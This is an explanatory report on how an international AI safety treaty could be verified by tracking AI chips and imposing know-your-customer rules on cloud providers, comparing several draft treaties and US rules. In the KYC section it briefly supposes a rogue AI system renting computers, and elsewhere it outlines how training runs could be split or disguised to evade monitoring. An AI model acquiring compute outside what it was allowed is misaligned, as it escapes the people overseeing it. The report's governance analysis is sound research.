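# Verifying an international AI safety treaty through the compute supply chain and know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

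## What a treaty on AI would check, and why it starts with chips

An international AI safety treaty would be an agreement between states to limit, or at least to license and monitor, the training of the most powerful AI models. No such treaty exists. Researchers and campaigners have published drafts because they worry that models beyond a certain level of ability could cause a catastrophe and that no country will hold back while its rivals continue. The drafts differ much more over what to forbid than over how to check compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that most of their measures were slight variants of one another; most also concern hardware.

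AI chips are processors built for the vast amounts of simple arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. People in the field call both the chips and the calculating power they supply "compute". Developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers using huge quantities of data, and to run the finished model for users. A treaty could check compute at two points. Inspectors could follow chips through the supply chain, from the factory to the data centre. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could be required to establish who their customers are, as banks have long had to do under know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

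Each party to a treaty would have a reason to cheat, because a country that secretly kept training larger models after the others stopped might gain a military and economic lead. Every government can see that the others have this incentive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore ask how the United States and China could check on each other, and they assume that a cheating state would have plenty of money and skill. They also allow that a treaty might not be needed if export controls and tight security preserved the American lead, since the United States could then regulate frontier development at home, at least for a while.

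A treaty would start with chips because a large training run needs many of them, along with a building to hold them and the power to run them, and those are hard to do without. Much of what else goes into a model is impractical to inspect. The code is text, and the finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy onto a few storage drives.

### How much hardware a training run takes

The standard measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, and the published drafts set their bans at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Some rules instead use FLOP per second, which measures how fast a cluster of chips could compute rather than the total operations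 in a finished run.

A training run that reaches a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 29,000 H100 chips running day and night for 100 days, or a single H100 running for about 8,000 years. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. The estimate therefore assumes that each chip averages 40% of its peak, or 396 trillion operations a second, which comes to about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP per chip over the 100 days.

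Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so this run would draw close to 30 megawatts, enough for more than 20,000 American homes. Epoch AI, which collects data on the computing behind AI, estimates the capital cost of a very large data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. At that rate, the hardware and building for this run would cost about $1.5 billion. A run of 10^26 FLOP is no longer extreme. The largest training run whose scale is publicly known, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have taken about 146,000 H100s the same hundred days.

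The 29,000 chips are an illustration, and a determined cheat could use fewer. Chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and major developers now use the shorter format widely in training. Doubling the speed halves the number of chips needed, as does doubling the training time, so the same run would need only about 7,300 chips with 8-bit numbers and 200 days. Better algorithms also achieve the same ability with less compute, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that any threshold will have to come down over the years.

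The chips also don't have to be in one building. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model over a network. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 5,000-chip cluster that looks harmless on its own but could contribute to a forbidden run. Six such clusters would roughly match the run worked out above. This is one of their reasons for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They add that a covert data centre may be hard to find, that chips are more closely tied to the activity a treaty is meant to control, and that very few companies can make them.

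### From the lithography machine to the cloud customer

AI chips are made with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of these machines and could report each one it delivers and its location. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the world's most advanced processors. It also dominates the next step, packaging, which uses a technique called CoWoS to join the processor to its memory. TSMC could report how many silicon wafers it processes for each customer and how many finished packages leave the plant.

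AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is fast enough to keep the processor supplied with data. Three firms make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors could check their delivery records against TSMC's. Each model of chip takes a known amount of memory, so if the memory makers shipped far more than the declared chips could use, the excess could indicate undeclared chips.

Chip designers, which sell their chips or use them themselves, come next in the supply chain. The main ones are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and, in China, Huawei. A designer could give each chip a serial number and report its first buyer. Chips are harder to track after that. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its count of chip owners explains, so the first buyer may be a firm that assembles servers and never runs a model. The server builder would have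 to report which chips went into which machine and who bought each machine. The data-centre owner could then confirm that the chips arrived and report any that it later moves, sells or scraps. The cloud customer is last in the chain and may never see a chip. Only the cloud provider can report who that customer is and how much computing it uses.

The scheme is plausible because only a handful of plants make frontier AI chips. Girish Sastry and colleagues made this case early, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Koopmanschap and Barten, who find the industry just as concentrated in 2026, propose to track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation, refuse transfers outside the monitored system by default, and halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor. If all else failed, the parties could stop production altogether by closing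 those few plants. Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider a secret factory for frontier chips a realistic worry for now, because the plants are too large and complex.

China's own production complicates this a little. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if the company cannot get foreign memory. Nvidia's output is so large that even a small percentage of it is a substantial amount of compute, so a treaty that included China would need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

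The larger gap is the chips that have already left the factory, though the industry's growth is shrinking their share of the total. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of what existed at the end of that year was less than a year old. If growth stays near that pace, a system that registers only new chips would soon cover most of the world's compute. But it would never cover the older chips, which are enough for a great many training runs.

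### Who holds the chips

No official register of AI chips exists. The best public substitute is Epoch AI's count, which is measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this unit by peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations a second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were running, since chips may be installed a quarter or two after they are sold.

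Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that an outsider can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to a named owner. (They write "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, counted as one block in the data, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known firms and unknown ones. They think further research would account for most of the remainder and leave on the order of a million unexplained.

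That result is excellent for a study of the industry, but not nearly good enough for a treaty. The run of 10^26 FLOP needed 29,000 H100s, about 0.15% of the world total, so a million unexplained H100-equivalents could carry out more than thirty such runs at once. Even a count that was 99% complete would miss enough chips for six runs.

The count is also inferred from company accounts, analysts' estimates and capital spending, and no one has checked it against the chips' serial numbers. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that an error in how the data handled Oracle's chips, corrected in April 2026, had inflated the total by around a million H100-equivalents. A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. The sites in Epoch AI's catalogue of large AI data centres held only 15% of the total when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote.

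Estimates of China's AI compute vary widely depending on which chips are counted. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but that figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by then. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count smuggled and rented chips as well, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, two and a half times the 1.12 million in the ownership data. Its author would be "shocked" if the estimate were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

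Most of the rest is easier to find. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. All of them except Meta are also major cloud providers, and two of the three leading developers of AI models rent compute from them. The table gives the median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with the main sources of each developer's chips.

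| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly its parent company's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

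The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere between 1 and 2.5 million, but the scale is still clear. If OpenAI had used all the compute it rented for a single job, it could in principle have finished the 10^26 run in under two days.

The company using a set of chips can also change while their location and owner stay the same. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. A register of serial numbers and addresses would not have shown that a different company was now using the chips, because they had not moved or changed owner.

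### Are all the chips known, who uses them, and what for?

A treaty's inspectors would have to answer all three of these questions, and each calls for different evidence.

Checking whether all the chips are known takes factory records, customs data, inspections and, for chips that these miss, intelligence work. Koopmanschap and Barten split this task into tracking new chips and finding old ones, and finding the old ones is much harder. Checking who uses the chips means looking at contracts and company ownership, and the cloud provider is the natural source for this information. Koopmanschap and Barten group KYC rules with cameras and inspectors as ways to monitor known facilities. It makes sense to treat KYC separately, because a provider can know exactly who its customer is and have no idea what the customer is computing.

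Checking what the chips are doing comes closest to the treaty's purpose. One way to do this is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre logs its chips' work, inspectors verify as much of the log as they can, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. A data centre with 50,000 H100s has 120 million chip-hours in a hundred days. If inspectors can confirm that 60 million were used to serve customers, the remaining 60 million are too few for the run, and the site appears to comply. But a cheating owner who ran the chips at 50% of their peak speed would need only 56 million. Two such sites could also split the run between them, even if neither had enough chip-hours alone.

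The two papers disagree about how hard it is to monitor known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is feasible, and that the search for hidden chips will fail first as thresholds come down. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult even to verify that known chips are not training a large model. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten put every chip in a monitored facility, give inspectors continuous physical access at the start, and let them cut the power when doubts remain. Scher and Thiergart agree that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, but say most of the technical methods still need years of development. Whether monitoring is feasible therefore depends on how much intrusion governments would accept, and Koopmanschap and Barten expressly leave sovereignty out of their analysis.

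## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and other drafts

The published drafts differ widely in how much intrusion governments would have to accept, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty is one of the lighter ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and then sets out this treaty as a list of provisions rather than a finished legal text. Developers could go on training very large models unless government testers judged the risk unacceptable. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and both the United States and China would have to take part.

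### Who does what under the conditional treaty

The rules would apply above a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, the bodies that several governments have created to test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide which compute counts toward it. Researchers disagree about whether a model's total should include only its initial training or also later training and the compute used to run it. Scholefield and colleagues do not name a figure. Most of the proposals they reviewed would start regulating somewhere between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some of those proposals would let a joint international laboratory work above the limit, but the conditional treaty has no such exemption.

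An institute or another public body would test each model above the threshold during development, with access to its inner workings. It could also ask the developer for a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risks stay below a set level. If the institute found the risk unacceptable, the governments in the treaty would have to make sure development paused.

Scholefield and colleagues write in their summary that AI safety institutes would have authority to pause development, but their provisions leave enforcement, including pauses, to the states. In practice, the state responsible would usually be the developer's own. Because in-depth testing can require security clearance, an institute might be able to do it only for models built in its own country, and the other parties would then have to accept its results. The United States would have to rely on China to test Chinese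 models honestly and stop any that failed, and China would have to rely on the United States to do the same. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

The tests are immature, and Britain's institute has said that they cannot certify a model as safe. Two competent institutes could therefore disagree about whether a model had met the condition for a pause, and the provisions include no way to settle the disagreement.

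Accredited private firms could audit each developer's information security and governance. Cloud providers would report, "to the best of their ability", how much compute their customers used. They would also have KYC duties much like those Egan and Heim (2023) proposed for American companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

To track the hardware, governments would require reports of chip sales and purchases, and officials would compare these with customs and financial data. They would also look from a distance for data centres and unusual power use, and inspectors would visit sites routinely or when they suspected a breach. Scholefield and colleagues think an international body might be best suited to carry out inspections because it would arouse less suspicion between states, but they leave the question open. They also set no penalties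 for states that break the rules.

Some of these measures don't need a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues consider security and governance audits ready to introduce now, along with KYC and reporting duties, which any country could impose on cloud providers within its borders. Building tracking devices into chips requires further research, and countries might have to replace or refit the chips already in use.

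They also rank verification methods from most to least feasible: customs and financial intelligence, remote sensing, inspections, and verification built into the hardware. The easiest methods reveal the least about training. A customs record can show that chips crossed a border, and a satellite image can show a building with a lot of cooling equipment, but neither shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions.

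### Four drafts compared

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has published a much stricter and more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades.

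*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, combines a ban on the largest training runs with a licensing system for smaller ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their users that would let governments halt training above a limit. The table's entries for *A Narrow Path* follow the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

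| | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | No fixed limit; a pause if testers find unacceptable risk | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | Training above 10^27 FLOP; computing speed above 10^19 FLOP per second | Training above a limit still to be chosen; 10^25 FLOP is an example |
| Allowed under supervision | Training above a threshold that the institutes choose | Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Training from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, with a licence | No separate figure |
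| Cloud providers | KYC; reports of customers' compute use | No KYC duty | KYC; reports of compute use | KYC; logs of use; no large-scale access for unverified customers |
| Chip tracking | Sales reports, customs and financial data; devices in chips if research succeeds | From fabrication to a declared site | Registry of chip locations | An identifier for each chip and a record of its owners and transfers |
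| Inspection | Routine and challenge inspections; inspecting body undecided | Continuous presence on site; challenge inspections | On-site inspectors | Regular audits; surprise inspections |

Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as the Pause Button proposal's threshold for a ban. But Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that figure only as an example of what regulators cite, and they focus more on how to revise a limit than on how to choose one. An expert panel would test new models on a broad range of abilities and could lower the limit when a model matched earlier performance with less compute.

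Crossing the limit in *A Narrow Path* takes about a thousand times as much hardware as crossing the one in the MIRI draft. Under the assumptions that gave 29,000 H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred-day run would cross MIRI's limit with about 290 chips and the limit in *A Narrow Path* with about 290,000. Inspectors enforcing the lower limit would have to check clusters that a university could own, while the higher one concerns only the largest data centres in the world.

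*A Narrow Path* also limits speed, though, which makes it stricter than its headline figure suggests. Ten thousand H100s have a combined peak of about 10^19 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that peak, a cluster at the speed limit would complete only about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days and would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27. The speed limit would therefore stop most runs long before the ban on total compute did, unless a developer joined several clusters together. It would also outlaw many existing data centres as they now operate, such as Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

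### The sixteen-chip limit

Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count together if they are in the same place, are connected by fast network links, or work jointly on one task. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

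The limit of 16 H100s comes from the training thresholds. Running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban starts. An owner who stayed within the limit could therefore train small models freely, but training a forbidden one would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a lower limit in some respects, and they accept that it may have to fall to eight, but smaller clusters are harder to find.

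Even a limit of 16 chips may be too low to enforce quickly. The draft gives governments 120 days to locate and declare every cluster above the limit, but the accompanying implementation plan allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

The draft sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training developers use to add skills to a finished model or change its behaviour. It also counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download, so no treaty could recall them. Without the separate limit, a developer could add almost another 10^24 FLOP to one of these models and end up with a model well beyond what the main threshold was meant to allow.

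The sixteen-chip rule is less effective at enforcing this lower limit. By the same arithmetic, sixteen H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of legal size could therefore carry out a prohibited upgrade of an existing model in that time, and inspectors would have no routine reason to visit.

For a training run using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It could use only training methods on an approved list. Outside these declared runs, the chips could still serve existing models. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

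New chips would be monitored from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility. Taiwan makes most of them, but China would be unlikely to accept Taiwan as a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear power, in which Taiwan accepts international inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

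Challenge inspections would be easier to block under the agreement than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the agreement's Executive Council had approved the visit by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own council vote to stop it.

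The council would also need consensus to find that a party had broken the agreement. The main deterrent against the two strongest members would be a different article, which lets any party act on credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence. Governments would normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and could then turn to cyberattacks or military strikes on the hardware. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. The conditional treaty has nothing comparable, so countries could sign or break it more easily.

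### Why most drafts leave out customer checks

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found KYC requirements for cloud providers in only two, *A Narrow Path* and the Pause Button. This count slightly understates the idea's popularity, because four of the eight are studies of verification methods rather than complete agreements, and the comparison leaves out the conditional treaty, which Barten co-wrote.

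The MIRI draft shows why a treaty might not need KYC. Once every cluster above sixteen chips is in a monitored building, inspectors can check the work directly, and the same training runs are forbidden no matter who pays for them. Even a customer from a country outside the agreement could rent chips, because those chips would be monitored like the rest. Scher and colleagues mention barring such customers from the cloud only as an extra step governments could take if necessary.

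The conditional treaty puts no permanent inspectors in data centres, so someone else has to notice when a customer has used enough compute to cross the threshold. The cloud provider is in the best position to do so, which makes KYC most useful in a less intrusive treaty.

Know-your-customer rules could still help enforce the stricter kind of treaty. A developer could improve one model in several stages, each below 10^22 FLOP, and rent chips at a different site each time under a different company's name. Inspectors at each site would see a small run that needed no approval. They would be more likely to connect the runs if the providers had established who owned the companies.

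### Could governments agree to any of this?

Critics of the treaty approach doubt that governments will sign such a treaty soon. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, two of the critics Scholefield and colleagues discuss, point to geopolitical and economic competition, the different policies of the United States, China and the European Union, and how slowly states negotiate and ratify treaties. They would rather strengthen existing institutions, including the UN, the G7, standards bodies and the safety institutes. Governments would begin with non-binding declarations and shared norms, which might lead to binding agreements later.

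José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour a framework convention, in which states first agree on general aims and institutions and then negotiate detailed protocols, as they did with the UN climate convention. They recommend listing the likely protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them, so that the convention does not remain vague. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest an international organisation that would certify countries against common standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, giving those countries a reason to join.

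Softer agreements would suit some kinds of verification quite well. A government can order audits and KYC checks under its own laws and publish the results to reassure others. But a voluntary code gives nobody the right to enter a rival's data centre, where the hardest questions about compliance arise.

Scholefield and colleagues reply that the risks are too severe, and cross borders too easily, for voluntary measures to be enough. They accept that a treaty may require a change in how the public and politicians see the danger, and that people may respond only after AI has caused concrete harm. They therefore want companies to report incidents, and they hope the measures available now will build the evidence and technical ability needed for a treaty. This is a good argument that a treaty is needed, but it does little to show that governments would agree to one.

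The conditional treaty might also be less effective once countries have signed it. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. The conditional treaty doesn't concern trade or finance and has no enforcement mechanisms. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and sharing AI's benefits the most promising incentives for countries to comply, but their list of provisions includes neither.

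Scher and colleagues write that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop AI development, and they acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and they outline a staged path to the agreement as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The two governments would start with a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. Later they would make confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems and the locations of their data centres, and would warn each other before large training runs. They would then test verification methods while negotiating the limits, and the full agreement would take effect after that.

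Going slowly would make the treaty harder to verify, a problem that arms-control negotiators have seldom faced. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and sixteen H100s could train it in about a week. Their proposed agreement would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. But the ban would begin only with the full agreement, so each year that governments spent on the earlier stages would shrink the clusters that inspectors eventually had to find by two-thirds.

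## Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

Proposals for know-your-customer rules in cloud computing copy banks' existing duties. An American bank must identify its customers, assess the risk each one poses, look more closely at the risky ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. If a customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own a large share. FinCEN, a unit of the US Treasury, enforces these duties and investigates what the banks report.

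*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, the 2023 proposal that the conditional treaty draws on, applies the same steps to compute. Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in American export controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them, and American providers had no duty to find out who was renting. Providers can also cut off a customer at any time, which gives them more control over rented chips than anyone has over chips already sold abroad.

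### Egan and Heim's scheme, step by step

The checks would apply only to customers who use at least about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so very few customers would need to be checked at first. The provider would calculate each customer's total from the chip-hours billed, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. Anyone who needs thousands of connected chips also has to book them in advance, usually through the provider's sales staff.

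The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and lists of directors and board members. For senior staff and every beneficial owner, it would need a full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document. It would check these details against government registers, ask what the compute was for, and look into anyone the company was subletting it to. Egan and Heim add in a footnote that requiring customers to be genuine legal entities could also stop a rogue AI system from renting computers.

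The government would define what counts as high risk. Egan and Heim suggest several warning signs: being on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. The provider would report customers who fit a high-risk profile and keep records on the rest. It would also keep monitoring how much compute each customer used and in what pattern, because a customer who rented chips to run a finished model might start training a new one. Officials could order the provider to pause or end the service and fine providers that ignored the rules.

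A treaty would need more than the scheme's reports of suspicious customers, because a well-known American developer with clear ownership would match few of the warning signs. A sudden jump in its demand for compute might trigger a report, but a steady series of ordinary frontier training runs might not. The conditional treaty therefore separately requires providers to report how much compute their customers use.

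### What a provider can see

Cloud providers already hold much of the information these rules call for, because they need it to bill customers and keep their machines working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles a provider could play: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules. The paper rates record keeping and cutting off accounts as highly feasible today. The feasibility of verification depends on what the provider is trying to find out.

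| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Server measurements | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, at a cost in speed |
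| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Hidden from the provider by design |

Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days and is billed for 1.44 million chip-hours. If the chips average 40% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, as in the earlier examples, they complete about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider may not know the true percentage, but it can calculate that the chips would complete at most about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed, or 10^25 with 8-bit numbers. The provider can therefore prove from its billing records alone that this customer did not carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP on these chips in that month.

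Billing records can't show whether the customer broke a lower limit. MIRI's draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and this customer had enough compute for a run twice that size. But it might instead have trained fifty small models or spent the month answering users' questions, and the bill would look the same.

To tell these cases apart, the provider would have to look at how the chips behaved. According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run keeps many chips busy at a fairly constant rate, sends data between them in recognisable patterns, and exchanges little data with the outside world. A model that serves the public, by contrast, has to communicate with its users. Six commercial providers interviewed by Heim and colleagues said they often already collect such measurements to improve their services.

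Software can sort workloads by such measurements quite well under laboratory conditions. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers distinguished AI workloads of ten designs with 95% accuracy, using a collection of more than 3,000 workloads. But researchers in this field mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate would be a problem in practice. A provider that wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 lawful jobs would have 50 false alarms to investigate, when there might be only one forbidden run to find, or none.

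A customer could also disguise a training run by using unusual number formats, adding outside traffic or leaving chips partly idle. All of these waste compute, which might deter a company on a run costing tens of millions of dollars but would be less likely to deter a government that wanted the model for military reasons.

Providers currently have to read a customer's code and data to check which data the customer trained on, what design the model has, or whether the customer ran a required safety test. Confidential computing might change this. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that keeps the customer's work secret from the provider but can produce evidence about what ran. A customer could use it to prove one fact, such as the amount of compute in a training run, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial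 use.

### The American draft rules of 2024

In 2024, the US government proposed two rules that would have introduced parts of such a system. One would have required cloud providers to identify their customers, and the other would have required AI developers and owners of large clusters to report directly to the government.

An executive order of January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks and moving on before investigators could trace them. President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, added a requirement that the companies report foreigners who trained large models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, combined both requirements in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published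 that January.

Every American provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would then have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners, using methods it chose itself. BIS defined a beneficial owner as anyone who had substantial control of the customer or owned at least 25% of it. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or fell out of use, and report to BIS each year how often they had failed to verify someone's identity. Deliberate violations could have brought criminal penalties.

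If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report the customer's details and the existence of the training run. American customers would have been exempt, so the rule would have done little to monitor most of the leading developers.

Much of the opposition arose because the identity checks had no compute threshold. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, argued that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to include blogging platforms and online storage. It also pointed out that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone. BIS had estimated that one check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, but the coalition cited a survey of banks in which a review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. A presidential advisory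 committee on telecommunications security had already concluded that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and might cause friction with allies.

These are good objections to checking everyone who rents a web server, but they are much weaker against Egan and Heim's narrower scheme. Assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer with 2,000 H100s would pay about $2.9 million for the month, and even a $4,500 review would add less than 0.2%. A delay of several months would matter more than the fee, though a customer planning a run this large could start the paperwork early.

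The reporting rule followed in September 2024. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) sets out a quarterly system for American companies with models or clusters above the thresholds in Biden's order. Those thresholds were 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. Companies would have reported what they had done in the past quarter and what they planned for the next six months, then had 30 days to answer BIS's questions about their security, who held the finished models, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. BIS had already collected such information once, through a mandatory survey in January 2024.

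A cluster would have needed about 100,000 H100s, at their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, to reach the cluster threshold, but 29,000 could finish a reportable training run in a hundred days. The developer would still have had to report the run, but BIS might have had no separate report of the cluster to compare it with. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to using compute thresholds at all.

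Neither draft took effect. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the mandate for the reporting rule and for the parts of the customer rule about AI training. The identity checks had a separate basis in the 2021 order, which Trump had signed in his first term, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the customer rule as a proposal in March 2025. In November 2026, a new BIS rule imposed a narrower duty on chip suppliers, requiring them to ask whether foreign data centres had customers from China or certain other countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

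### How well the checks work in finance

The best evidence on whether companies check their customers comes from a field experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, *Global Shell Games* (2012). They studied firms that set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these firms should identify their clients, because criminals use shell companies, which have no real business, to hide their ownership of money. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company discreetly, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in about 180 countries. They varied the emails at random, so that some appeared to come from low-risk countries and others contained signs of corruption or terrorist financing.

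Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. At that rate, a client would need fewer than five replies on average to find a firm that asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the international standard made them no more likely to follow it, and offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

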